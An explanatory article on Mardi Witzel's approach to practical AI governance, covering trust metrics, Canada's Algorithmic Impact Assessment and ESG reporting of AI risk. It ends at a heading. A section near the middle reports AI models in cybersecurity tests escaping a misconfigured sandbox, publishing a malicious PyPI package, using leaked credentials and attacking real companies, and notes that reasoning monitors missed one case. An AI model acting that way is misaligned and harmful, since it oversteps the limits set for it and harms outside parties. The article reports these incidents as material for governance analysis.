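# Mardi Witzel on practical AI governance, board oversight and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

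## Who is Mardi Witzel, and what does Witzel mean by AI governance?

Mardi Witzel is a Canadian executive and writer who works on AI governance, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks that keep an organisation's use of artificial intelligence safe, lawful and ethical. She runs PolyML, a small machine-learning company, and writes on AI policy for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. She came to the field late, from two decades of board work rather than from computer science or law.

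When Witzel discusses AI governance, she usually has in mind an ordinary organisation, such as a bank, a hospital or a car-parts factory, that has bought or built an AI system and now has to answer for it. Such an organisation can easily find published principles to endorse, and she asks what its staff and directors then have to do. Many others who discuss AI governance are thinking of statutes, treaties or the conduct of the few laboratories that build the most powerful models. Witzel also follows the statutes closely.

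### Career

Witzel studied politics at Queen's University and later took an MBA at Wilfrid Laurier University. She spent her early career at NCR Corporation, the American maker of cash registers and bank machines, where she held divisional management roles in product management and marketing, according to PolyML's team page. She later moved into board work, and the author's note in *AI-Related Risk* (2023), a CIGI paper she wrote with Niraj Bhargava, lists 20 years of experience in not-for-profit governance, stakeholder engagement and strategic planning. She also represents the public on the council of CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, and is in her third term there, according to PolyML's page.

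In a 2024 interview with Voices of Leadership, a podcast about members of the International Women's Forum, Witzel said that four years earlier she had known nothing about AI. She had gone back to studying governance because she enjoyed board work and expected to do more of it. Her first course, from a group called Competent Boards, covered ESG (environmental, social and governance), a framework for managing and reporting risks that ordinary accounts leave out. Her second was the designation programme that the Institute of Corporate Directors (ICD), a Canadian body for board members, runs through the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. She noticed a half-day course on AI governance in the ICD's booklet and signed up for that too.

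During the half day, Witzel noticed that the teachers talked about AI risk much as her ESG teachers had talked about environmental and social risk, as something that can create or destroy a company's value over many years without showing up in this year's profit. That observation later led to the 2023 paper's proposal that companies should report AI risk within ESG.

She then spent about eight months reading on her own. She began with the European Union's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act, published in April 2021, and read its 130 or so pages with the help of a friend who is a lawyer with a master's degree in EU law. Witzel thus started with the duties lawmakers meant to attach to AI, whereas most people start with what the technology does, and her later work keeps that order. The reading led to a white paper, "sort of a primer for boards", on how directors should think about AI risk.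 By her account, she spoke to directors at an ICD chapter in 2021, within months of the EU proposal. She recalls opening by asking how many of them thought they had come into contact with AI that day, a question she says nobody would bother to ask now.

Witzel's reading led to a job after she asked two people for help. Articles in business and technology journals contradicted one another, so she took her questions to Joseph Lafleur, then PolyML's chief executive, who referred her to the company's chief scientist, Gaston Gonnet. Gonnet is a computer scientist who co-founded the software company OpenText and led the University of Waterloo's project to computerise the Oxford English Dictionary. He taught Witzel about machine learning and its risks over several months. She also asked Jim Balsillie, CIGI's founder, for advice, which led to her introduction to the think tank.

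Witzel applied for a couple of board seats and reached the last few candidates, but was not chosen. She attributes this partly to boards still wanting people with long executive careers. She instead went to NuEnergy.ai, where she worked for a couple of years, and then to PolyML. The 2023 paper calls her an "associate" of NuEnergy.ai, while a PolyML profile gives her former title at NuEnergy.ai as vice president. She was a member of PolyML's board in August 2023, and by the 2024 interview she had left NuEnergy.ai and was PolyML's chief executive.

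PolyML also calls her a co-founder. This is a little odd, since the company's team page lists a developer as joining in 2018, about two years before Witzel says she knew anything about AI. The title presumably refers to her part in building the company in its present form.

She has also advised on AI policy. In 2024 she sat on an expert working group that helped the province of Ontario write rules for its own use of AI, and on the AI ethics advisory panel of the Digital Governance Council, which helps private companies develop frameworks for using AI safely. PolyML's page now describes the Ontario role as past.

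### The three organisations

CIGI publishes research on policy for the digital era. It describes itself as independent and non-partisan, and it has received money from the Canadian and Ontario governments and from Balsillie. Witzel calls herself a "reasonably frequent writer" there, on AI, machine learning and innovation more broadly. Her main publication with it is this one:

- *AI-Related Risk*, written with Niraj Bhargava and published in August 2023 as number 279 in the think tank's series of papers, which makes the case for bringing financially important AI risks into the new global standards for sustainability reporting.

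The primer for boards seems to be a separate and earlier piece, since Witzel places it before her introduction to CIGI.

NuEnergy.ai, based in Ottawa, sells AI governance as a service. Bhargava, its co-founder and chief executive, described the business in *NuEnergy.ai leads on the Governance of AI*, a 2020 interview with the Canadian electronics magazine EP&T. The firm trains managers, writes governance frameworks with each client, and supplies software called the Machine Trust Platform. The software monitors a client's AI against questions about ethics and trust that the client has helped to frame. Witzel says most of the firm's work is for the federal government. One early job was a course for more than 50 senior leaders at Transport Canada.

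PolyML, short for Poly-Algorithm Machine Learning, builds software that finds patterns in large, messy data sets. Its first product, developed with the manufacturer Martinrea and federal innovation funding, is for robotic welding in car-parts factories. Welding robots throw off sparks, called expulsions, that wear down the weld head and spatter the part, and a factory may slow its line to avoid them. Sensors record pressure, current, resistance and sound. The software searches perhaps hundreds of thousands of these readings for the two or three variables that contribute most to the sparks, so that engineers can adjust them. Witzel says the same technique would work on bank fraud or genetic data, and that it produces models whose workings people can read directly.

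### What Witzel means by AI governance

In the *Voices of Leadership* interview, Witzel defines AI governance as an organization's ability to set "policies and guardrails" for using AI safely and ethically. Under this definition, the organization using AI is responsible for governing that use, so a bank that buys a credit model from a vendor has to govern how it uses the model even though it wrote none of the code.

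Witzel uses "safe" broadly. The near-term risks she lists are unfair treatment, privacy breaches, security flaws and physical harm, along with mass disinformation now that generative AI is widely available. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, thinks AI is a real threat to human survival, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, strongly disagreed. Witzel finds it hard to judge who is right, but she sees no reason not to prepare. Her method is built for the near-term risks. A company can count how many loan applicants its model turns down, but it has no comparable way to measure how much it contributes to the risk of human extinction.

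The key word in Witzel's definition is "guardrail", by which she means a limit stated as a metric, with somebody who measures it and monitors the system against it. People in the industry often use the word more loosely, for any safety measure. By Witzel's standard, a paragraph on a company's website about its commitment to responsible AI is not a guardrail.

She contrasts this with the frameworks that began to appear around 2018. There are hundreds of them around the world, she says, and they mostly repeat the same 10 or 15 principles. AI should be explainable, transparent and secure. It should respect privacy and serve people, and someone inside the organisation should be accountable for it so that anyone it harms has recourse. She doesn't object to these principles, but she thinks the interesting work of the past few years has been operationalising them, which means turning each one into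 something that staff do.

### From a principle to a check

Take "AI should be fair", and a bank whose model predicts which loan applicants will default. (Lending is one of Witzel's own examples of a high-stakes use; the details and figures here are illustrative.)

The bank first needs a metric, such as the approval rate for women divided by the approval rate for men. Then it needs a threshold, say 0.80, the ratio that American regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. It names an owner, perhaps the head of consumer lending, who has the authority to suspend the model. It also schedules a review every quarter and whenever engineers retrain the model.

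Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 54% of women in March. The ratio is 0.90, so nobody has to act. In September it approves 60% of men and 45% of women. The ratio has fallen to 0.75, so the head of consumer lending has to find out why and either fix the model or switch it off. With only the principle, the September figures might have led to a discussion, but more likely nobody would have calculated them.

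The review date matters because the model's surroundings change after launch, and a single check before launch would miss the effect on its outputs. Witzel calls AI a "life cycle technology" and gives the example of a model trained on summer data and then used in winter, whose outputs shift even though nobody has changed the code.

The principle of fairness did not determine which metric the bank should pick. The bank could instead have asked whether, among applicants who would have repaid, the model refuses women more often than men. That is arguably a better question, but it is harder to answer because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a model may also pass one test and fail the other. Operationalising a principle therefore still leaves an ethical argument over which metric and number to choose, but other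 people can at least see what the bank chose and object to it.

### Translators and small firms

Witzel thinks most companies lack the person to make that choice. Their engineers write code and build models, while their managers run business units and have a budget to spend on data but do not speak the engineers' language. She sees jobs appearing for "translators" who understand the technology well enough to question the engineers, and can then tell a manager what a system would do for the business, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. In the lending example, the translator would notice that the engineers' default definition of fairness is not the one the bank's customers or lawyers would expect.

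Witzel largely fits this job description herself. She has never written code and says she works at a "largely conceptual level"; with PolyML's customers, she takes the conversation as far as she can and then brings in the technical team. She bases her view that companies need translators on what she has seen at work, and she expects the gap to narrow with time. She thinks legislators face a version of the same problem because they have to educate the public about a new technology as well as consult them. Her example was Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was then before a parliamentary committee. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, as Stevenson and da Mota note in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*.

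Witzel worries that the cost of all this will widen the "chasm" between large and small companies, with small ones either going without AI or using it without proper checks. A large company can give the work to its existing risk department, while a small one has to build the process from nothing. She offers no figures, but her concern is plausible because much of the cost is fixed. Choosing a fairness metric and arguing about the threshold takes about as long for a lender with a thousand customers as for one with a million. The concern is slightly awkward for an advocate of governance, since making the process she recommends more thorough would make the problem worse.

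### Commercial interest

Witzel has worked for NuEnergy.ai, which sells AI governance, and now leads PolyML, which sells interpretable models. NuEnergy.ai would have more customers if more organisations came to believe that they must measure trust in their AI, and so would PolyML if regulators insisted that people be able to see how a model reaches its decisions. She is open about PolyML's interest, and told *Voices of Leadership* that her knowledge of regulation is valuable to the company's clients and prospects because she can explain to them why interpretable AI matters. The 2023 paper, which she wrote with NuEnergy.ai's chief executive, lists both authors' affiliations at the front.

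How much this should count against her depends on the claim. Her interest in governance came before either job, and the general case for metrics and named owners would be just as strong if she had nothing to sell. It matters more for her claim about explainability, which she calls "foundational for trust" and considers necessary for judging how a system does on other measures, including fairness. She learned much of what she knows about machine learning from the chief scientist of the company whose interpretable models she now sells. The bank in the example above also calculated its fairness ratio without looking inside the model.

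## How does Witzel think trust in an AI system can be measured?

Witzel would measure trust by breaking it into separate qualities, such as accuracy, fairness and security, and attaching a metric to each. The metrics an organisation needs depend on what can go wrong. In *AI-Related Risk*, Witzel and Niraj Bhargava sort the risks into those that come from the technology and those that come from using it in an organisation. They write only about narrow AI, which performs particular tasks without general human-like intelligence, and they count ChatGPT as narrow.

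### Sources of risk

Witzel and Bhargava trace the technical risk to the data, the model and its use after launch. A company that wants to learn from its data has to give more people and systems access to it, which makes the data harder to secure and keep private. The data may also pass between partners or countries whose laws and ethics differ.

The model can also cause problems. Engineers can misapply an algorithm so that it finds patterns where none exist. A neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations, may predict well even though nobody can explain its outputs. Some models learn unsupervised, meaning that the algorithm looks for structure in the data without being given correct answers. A bank can check a model that predicts defaults against the loans that did default, but it has no correct answers for checking a model that sorts customers into groups.

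The third source is model drift, the change in a model's performance after deployment as the data it receives diverges from its training data. Witzel and Bhargava consider drift normal and think it is what sets machine-learning risk apart.

To put invented numbers on Witzel's seasonal example, suppose an electricity company trains a model to predict demand using winter days between −20 and 5 degrees. The model learns that demand is 1,000 megawatts at freezing point and falls by 20 megawatts for each degree of warming, as people turn down their heating. On a 30-degree day in July, it predicts 400 megawatts. Actual demand is 950 because people have switched on their air conditioning, but the model would still pass the test it passed in January.

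The electricity company would notice drift within a day, but a lender may wait years to learn who defaults. The lender therefore has to look for it indirectly, for instance by comparing this month's applicants with the people in the training data.

The paper also names four organisational factors:

- Speed and scale. A loan officer with a bad rule misjudges a few applicants a day, while a model with the same rule misjudges everyone who applies.
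- AI as empowering. The technology strengthens whoever has access to it and, because its outputs rest on data, encourages organisations to automate more decisions.
- The life cycle again, this time as a management problem, since a firm needs policies and structures that still work long after launch.
- Ethics, meaning the demands that AI be fair, explainable, safe and so on.

The last of these is more a list of promises than a source of risk, but most of the metrics come from it.

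### NuEnergy.ai's trust index

NuEnergy.ai, Bhargava's firm and Witzel's former one, sells a method for quantifying those promises. The method belongs to the firm, and Witzel is not an inventor on its patent, but it fairly closely matches her idea of a guardrail.

After the firm has trained the client's managers and written a framework with them, the client develops questions about ethics and trust for assessing its AI. A police force considering facial recognition might ask whether the system misidentifies dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, a concern Bhargava raised with EP&T. The firm helps find a measurement for each question, and its Machine Trust Platform monitors the system against those measurements. Bhargava told OBJ's *Techopia Live* that the hosted version of the platform launched through a pilot with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

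The results feed into a Machine Trust Index, a score from 0 to 100. According to VentureBeat's *NuEnergy.ai secures a patent on its framework for responsible AI governance*, the index covers areas including privacy, fairness, bias and security, and NuEnergy.ai can add measures for a particular industry. Other measures track drift over time. The abstract of the patent, *Methods and systems for the measurement of relative trustworthiness* (Bhargava, Speckeen and colleagues, 2023), describes a mix of automated and manual evaluation. The patent's inventors include Gaston Gonnet, the PolyML scientist who taught Witzel about machine learning.

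Neither Bhargava's interviews nor the abstract gives the weights, the formula, a pass mark or any client's score. The full specification presumably includes more, since a patent has to describe its invention in some detail, but it would not contain the questions and weights that each later client chooses.

The abstract also mentions a function that automatically modifies the evaluation criteria. This may be sensible when the technology changes quickly, but it makes the score harder to interpret. If a system goes from 70 to 76 in a year, a director will want to know whether the system improved or the criteria changed.

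Trust scores do not have to be opaque. Cirne and Calambur (2024), in *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML*, published theirs in full. The two work at the business-software company Workday. They list measurements under seven headings taken from the US standards agency NIST, and give each measurement a weight. Some entries are rates, such as the share of correct predictions, and others are simply 1 if a safeguard exists and 0 if it does not. The trust score is the weighted sum:

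W = m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + … + mₙsₙ

Here each m is a measurement and each s is its weight. Weights can be negative, so that crashes lower the score, and the authors limit the score to between −1 and 1. Their simulated example scores about 0.64. A reader who thinks the authors undervalued privacy can change its weight and recalculate.

### What a single score can hide

Publishing the formula does not solve the problem of adding unlike things together. For example, an invented lending model might score 95 for accuracy, 92 for security, 90 for privacy, 88 for transparency and 35 for fairness. With equal weights, its index is 80. If the bank's pass mark is 75, the model passes by five points even though it treats one group of applicants badly. If fairness falls to 30 the next year and security rises to 97, the index is still 80, and a board that sees only the index will not know that either score has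 changed.

One fix is to set a minimum for every measure, so that a model with a fairness score below 60 fails, whatever its average. Another is not to average the scores. A method from a working group at the engineering body IEEE gives seven separate scores, one for each principle, including accountability, transparency and fairness.

Witzel's definition of a guardrail also supports this, since it doesn't require a single number. The 2023 paper recommends that companies disclose a range of measures to investors. The index is attractive because people without technical training can read it, and Bhargava wants boards to be able to do so. But a competent director, who already has to read a balance sheet, can understand seven numbers.

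A more basic objection is that NuEnergy.ai's clients develop their own questions. A company that suspects its model is unfair has an obvious reason to ask mostly about security. Bhargava told VentureBeat that his firm works as an independent third party because companies that govern their own AI bring their own biases. Letting those companies choose the questions seems to reintroduce some of those biases.

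Bhargava replies that no single set of questions suits every AI system, and he has a point. Error rates by skin colour matter a great deal for facial recognition and not at all for a welding robot, and a fixed list covering both would make each user answer pages of irrelevant questions. But this shows only that some questions should vary. Every lender could answer the same core questions about fairness and then add its own. Without that core, a score of 80 at one bank cannot be compared with a score of 80 at another.

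Some people would reject the exercise from the start. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, describes four competing views of trustworthy AI, only one of which treats trust as something to measure. Another view is concerned with power, and someone who holds that view would ask why the police force writes the questions rather than the people it films.

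### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian government departments that automate an administrative decision, even partly, must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire written by the government. The answers place the system between Level I (little to no impact) and Level IV (very high impact), and the level determines the requirements for peer review, human involvement and other checks. The assessment measures how much harm a system could do, unlike NuEnergy.ai's index, which measures how well a system behaves. The two can be used together, and NuEnergy.ai has built the assessment into its platform.

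The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, which produce a raw impact score. Another 41 questions about consultation and safeguards produce a mitigation score of up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its raw score. The final score as a percentage of the maximum determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

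Consider two invented departments with equally risky systems, one of which has a single extra mitigation point:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 90 | 90 |
| Mitigation score | 61 of 77 (79.2%) | 62 of 77 (80.5%) |
| Deduction | none | 13.5 |
| Final score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of 169 | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Level | III | II |

Strangely, departments that do not know the answer to a question are instructed to select the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, a department that never found out whether there was a problem therefore gets the same score as one that investigated and found none.

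Even with fixed questions, the result depends a lot on who answers them. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that triages recalculations of employment insurance benefits, about 300,000 of which arise in a normal year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the claims with no change and have officers work on the rest. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the model received a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I. A raw score of 30 would be about 18% of today's maximum.

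Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data. Only five came from questions about how far the decision could affect rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment, because the department chose "little to no impact" every time. It also answered that the claimants were not particularly vulnerable, which is debatable for people living on employment insurance. It said the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but later said the system could not produce reasons for its decisions when required.

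Level I may still be right, because staff make random spot checks and an officer redoes the calculation if a claimant asks about the file. But in the department's own worst case, the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more money, and that person may not know to ask. Level I requires neither a peer review nor a human in the decision. However, departments must publish their final assessments, so an outsider can examine and dispute each answer.

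### Explainability

Witzel puts explainability first among these qualities. She thinks people should know how a model reached its output when that output affects somebody's health, finances or basic rights. By contrast, she told Voices of Leadership that it hardly matters how Netflix arrives at a recommendation. She ties fairness to explainability because people can better judge whether a model treats applicants fairly if they can see how it turns inputs into outputs.

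Companies can explain an AI system's output by using an interpretable model, whose workings people can read directly, or by applying a second method to a black box afterwards to estimate which inputs mattered. A common worry about the second kind, called a post hoc explanation, is that the estimate may not match what the model did. Witzel calls for a challenge to post hoc explanations in *Explainable AI Policy*, a later CIGI paper, and PolyML sells the alternative, interpretable models.

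PolyML's welding software, which identifies the two or three variables that contribute most to sparks, shows the benefit of reading a model directly. A black box might predict every burst of sparks and still leave the engineers unsure whether to change the pressure or the current. The engineers can also test the explanation by adjusting the pressure and counting the sparks. This check is very useful because correlations in sensor data can mislead, but a bank cannot easily run the same experiment on its borrowers.

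Fairness is a harder case for Witzel's argument, because an auditor can measure it from the outside. An auditor could run 1,000 pairs of loan applications through a bank's model, with each pair identical except for the applicant's sex. If the model approves only the man in 60 pairs and only the woman in 10, the bank has strong evidence of discrimination without anyone looking inside the model. NuEnergy.ai, Witzel's former firm, does something similar. Bhargava told VentureBeat that the firm generates test data to measure the inputs and outputs of models whose training data it may not have, and that it spends as much time on methods for black-box models as on methods for open ones.

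Reading the model is not enough either. A lender might use a short, legible rule that never mentions sex but gives points for unbroken employment. The rule may look reasonable, but when the lender counts refusals, it may find that it has refused more women, because more women have taken time out to raise children.

An auditor can therefore measure fairness without first being able to explain the model, although an explanation helps a great deal afterwards. Once the count shows a gap, someone who can read the rule can see that employment history is causing the gap and change the rule. With an interpretable model, the auditor may also find a problem for a group they had not thought to compare.

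A better argument for explainability concerns the person affected by the decision. Marwala (2026), in *Rational Opacity*, argues that a decision can be statistically optimal and still unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it. An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know what counted against her so that she can correct an error or appeal, and she can't learn that from the bank's approval ratio of 0.90 last quarter. This argument fits Witzel's contrast between Netflix and lending, and it holds even if outside fairness audits work perfectly.

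### Does the danger lie mainly in management?

Witzel and Bhargava's approach assumes that the potential for really bad outcomes from AI has more to do with management and oversight than with any mystical capacity of the machine. They wrote in 2023 that there is "nothing super-human about today's AI technology" that should let it escape human control. They acknowledged that generative AI was trickier because its training data are so vast, but added that developers in theory still control what data the models receive.

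In the 2024 interview, Witzel still described all existing AI as narrow. She also thinks the world should prepare for an existential threat even while experts disagree about it. These views are compatible because the threat concerns later systems. But preparing requires some way of noticing when AI has become harder to control, and Witzel does not offer a metric for that.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Each test was a hacking exercise with a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in exercises built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

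Much of this supports Witzel and Bhargava. People had left the test environments open, so the models did not need superhuman powers to get out. The instructions did not define which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in released versions, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. In July, it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, which is roughly what a reader of the 2023 paper would expect.

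Anthropic changed its mind after looking more closely. It now thinks the models also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and pursued the task recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

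An employee's carelessness can explain why a connection was left open, but not why a model went through it and attacked strangers. This undercuts the claim that the danger lies mainly in management, at least for models that can act on their own for hours. Anthropic also searched its training for a root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find a definitive one, which weakens the idea that developers stay in control by choosing the training data.

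The incidents also expose a problem for measurement. Anthropic tests its models far more heavily than a bank or a car-parts factory could, yet its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When it later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its tests before release, but it learned that it needed this only after its models had broken into real systems. The exercise would count as a guardrail by Witzel's definition if somebody sets a limit and monitors it.

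## What should a board ask and disclose about its company's AI?

Witzel and Niraj Bhargava think directors should know who is accountable for the company's AI, which systems could change the company's value, and how well each one performs. They think the company should disclose whatever part of this matters to investors. In *AI-Related Risk*, they propose using ESG reporting under global standards written by the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The IFRS Foundation, which oversees accounting standards used in more than 140 countries, announced the ISSB in 2021 to replace competing ESG frameworks.

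### The case for using ESG

Witzel and Bhargava start from the claim that AI affects a company's value over many years, for better or worse. They treat AI as an intangible asset, like a patent or a good reputation. They cite a study by the consultancy Ocean Tomo in which intangibles rose from 17% of the market value of the S&P 500 in 1975 to 84% in 2015. The study shows that investors pay for much more than physical assets, but it is weak evidence about AI because few companies used much AI before 2015.

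Ordinary accounts miss much of this value and risk. A bank whose lending model breaks the law reports the same profit as before until a regulator fines it. ESG reporting is meant to disclose such risks earlier, and its supporters call them "pre-financial" because they expect the risks to affect the accounts eventually. Witzel and Bhargava conclude that AI risks belong in the ISSB's standards.

These premises show only that ESG reports could cover AI risk. A company could also describe it among the business risks in its annual report. James Brusseau, one of the few earlier writers they cite on the subject, found existing ESG ratings inadequate for AI and preferred to build a new model from ethical principles.

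Witzel and Bhargava chose ESG anyway, mostly for practical reasons. The ISSB was then writing a global baseline, and they thought it imprudent to leave AI out. ESG reporting was also a little further along in turning principles into practice. An international task force on climate disclosure had recommended that companies report who oversees climate risk, how it affects strategy, how they manage it, and what their emissions and targets are. The ISSB built its standards on those four headings. Witzel and Bhargava hoped that AI would come under similar controls, with chief financial officers accountable for monitoring and reporting it.

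### Financial and double materiality

Information is financially material if omitting, obscuring or misstating it could change an investor's decision. Double materiality also counts a company's effects on people and the environment, whether or not they cost the company anything. Suppose a delivery firm's routing software sends vans past a school all day. The danger to the children counts from the start under double materiality, but it becomes financially material only once it could change an investor's decision, perhaps because the town might ban the vans.

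Witzel and Bhargava keep to financial materiality because the ISSB does, so the ISSB could adopt their proposal without changing its purpose. They accept that wider disclosure has merits. They also mention an intermediate category, information about costs that one company imposes on the rest of the economy. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies bears those costs even if the company that caused them does well. Witzel and Bhargava would start with financial materiality and widen disclosure from there.

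The narrow test also fits Witzel's answer to the charge, common in the United States, that ESG is "woke". She told Voices of Leadership that she sees ESG as "a very business oriented concept" concerned with long-term value. That fairly describes financial materiality, but it does little to defend double materiality, which covers harms that may never affect a company's value and is probably closer to what the critics dislike.

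### What companies would publish

The authors of the proposal think three kinds of information can be material:

- the company's overall strategy, policies and procedures for AI
- the policies and procedures for each particular use
- measurements of how well the company and each system perform against their goals

They want the second kind because a company usually writes its AI policy at head office, while its business units choose and run the systems. The measurements would cover accuracy, fairness, explainability and the other qualities that make up trust.

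They then looked for this information in the SASB standards, which the ISSB took over and which set out disclosures for 77 industries. The standard for software and IT services seemed the most likely place. Its privacy and security metrics include the number of data breaches, the number of users whose information a company uses for secondary purposes, and its losses from privacy lawsuits. None of these metrics covers what a model does with the data. A software company could sell a hiring tool that rejects most qualified women and complete this part of the standard without mentioning it.

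*AI-Related Risk* ends with eight recommendations, aimed mainly at the ISSB's working groups:

1. Include AI in the global standards.
2. Write both general requirements and requirements for particular industries and topics.
3. Settle a definition of AI through consultation.
4. Have each company publish an Organizational AI Statement of Context, which describes its role with respect to AI.
5. Let that statement influence what else the company has to disclose.
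6. Consider tiers or thresholds, so that companies using only low-risk AI report less.
7. Adapt the ISSB's general questions to AI.
8. Review the SASB standards for missing AI risks, including those that differ by industry or between developers and users.

The Statement of Context would largely determine how a company reports on its AI. In it, the company would say whether it develops, buys or hosts AI, and whether it does so for its own use or for others. A light user could then cover AI in its general sustainability report, while a heavy developer, or a company with high-impact systems, would report on AI separately. A bakery with a scheduling app would therefore not have to fill in the same forms as a company that trains models. The proposal leaves open who decides that a use is low-risk, and a company writing its own statement has an incentive to understate its risks.

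A side benefit of the statement is that a company must first identify the AI it uses. The Canadian legal magazine Slaw's *What the Minutes Show* (2026) notes that AI often arrives in organisations without any deliberate decision to adopt it.

### Questions for directors

The appendix turns the ISSB's four headings into questions about AI. The most useful ones for a board are roughly these:

- Governance: Which body oversees AI, and how does it make sure that it has the skills to do so? How does it pass responsibility down to the people running each system?
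- Strategy: Which AI risks and opportunities could affect the business model, cash flow or cost of capital? Over how many years?
- Risk management: How does the company identify, rank and monitor AI risks, and is this part of its ordinary risk management?
- Metrics: What does the company measure, for itself and for each system? How did it define each metric, and did a third party validate it?

Elsewhere the authors suggest asking whether a company should report how it monitors model drift and how often drift occurs. They would also ask a developer whether any customer has been sued over AI the developer supplied. This is a clever question, because the developer's failures could otherwise appear only in its customers' reports.

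### An invented parts maker

A hypothetical company makes car-seat frames and earns $40 million a year. It has bought one AI system that adjusts its welding robots and another that ranks job applicants. In its Statement of Context, the company would say that it buys AI for its own use and does not develop or host any for others.

The welding system has cut expulsions, the sparks that damage parts, from 40 per 1,000 welds to 12. The directors ask whether a weak weld could leave the factory unnoticed, since a recall of 50,000 frames at $200 each would cost $10 million, a quarter of the year's profit. The plant manager sets a limit of 20 expulsions per 1,000 welds and has staff test some frames for strength every week, because fewer sparks do not guarantee a strong weld. In June the company changes its steel supplier and the rate rises to 30. The manager puts the robots back on fixed settings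 until engineers retrain the model.

The directors did not know about the second system, which came with an update to the company's recruitment software. They ask for its results by sex. It passed 600 of the 3,000 men who applied this year (20%) and 120 of the 1,000 women (12%). The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.60, below the 0.80 rule of thumb, so the head of human resources switches the ranking off.

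| | Welding robots | Applicant ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | Plant manager | Head of human resources |
| Limit | 20 expulsions per 1,000 welds | Women's pass rate at least 0.80 of men's |
| Worst result | 30 | 0.60 |
| Policy to publish | Weekly strength tests; fixed settings whenever the rate passes the limit | Quarterly comparison by sex; no ranking while the ratio is below the limit |
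| Numbers to publish | Months over the limit; recalls | Pass rates by sex; months switched off |

For the company as a whole, it would also publish which board committee oversees AI and how staff must register a new system before using it. The registration rule would have caught the recruitment update.

Under the investor's test, the welding risk is clearly material, but the hiring risk may not be. The company's lawyers think a discrimination claim would settle for about $300,000, less than 1% of profit, so the hiring risk may not count unless the bad publicity would cost much more than the settlement. Yet Witzel's own account of high-stakes AI puts decisions about people's rights and finances first. The authors partly anticipate this case, as they warn against dismissing a manufacturer's AI and give résumé screening as an example. But under their chosen test, the company could still leave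 the résumé screener out of the report.

### Google and Bard

Witzel and Bhargava's main evidence that AI risk can be financially material is the fall in Google's shares in February 2023, after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error. By their account, the shares fell 9%, a loss of about $100 billion, which they call the "literal embodiment" of the materiality of AI-related risk.

It looks more like a competitive risk. The error, about a space telescope, appeared in promotional material and harmed almost nobody. The day before, Microsoft had shown a new version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and investors feared that Google was losing its lead in search. The same mistake a year earlier would probably have gone unnoticed.

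Governance did fail in a small way, since somebody should have checked the advertisement. Still, if Google had already published everything that Witzel and Bhargava recommend, investors would have known which committee oversaw Bard and perhaps how often it made mistakes, but not whether Microsoft was about to take Google's customers. The shares had also recovered by May, so the episode is odd evidence for an argument about long-term value.

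Zillow would have been a better example. In 2021 the American property company closed its business of buying and reselling houses because it could not forecast prices well enough, and it wrote down the homes it held by about $300 million. A limit on forecast errors, with someone authorised to stop buying when errors exceeded it, might have reduced the loss. Investors would have wanted to know whether Zillow had such a limit.

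### Harms that never reach the accounts

If the parts maker's system had passed women at the same rate as men, 200 women would have got through instead of 120, so 80 women lost a chance at a job. The company still had 720 candidates for, say, 100 vacancies, so its profit did not change. The women have no way of knowing what happened.

The risk from discriminatory software becomes financial only if somebody discovers the discrimination and can make the company pay, though Witzel and Bhargava write that pre-financial risks are "destined to come home to roost". Financial materiality therefore depends heavily on the law. Investors need to know about the ratio of 0.60 in a country that punishes such software severely, but they may not need to in one that ignores it.

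Other harms occur before a system reaches its user. Huw Roberts, writing on how to check AI supply chains, highlights environmental damage, the treatment of workers and the exploitation of data. The parts maker's investors would probably never hear of these harms, because another company caused them.

The authors reply, reasonably, that one has to start somewhere. A narrow standard that companies follow would do more good than a broad one that the ISSB refuses to write. But their sample questions don't stay within the test they chose. One asks whether members of the public always have a right to know when a machine has made a decision about them, which is not really an investor's question.

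Investor reports can also win only limited public trust. In the Institute of Corporate Directors' podcast *Boards are having the wrong conversation about AI* (2025), Duncan Sinclair, chair of Deloitte Canada, puts Canada near the bottom of a ranking of citizens' confidence in how organisations are adopting AI. He attributes this partly to doubts about whether those organisations see AI as a way to benefit people or to raise shareholder returns. A report about effects on shareholder returns is unlikely to settle those doubts.

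### Does disclosure change what companies do?

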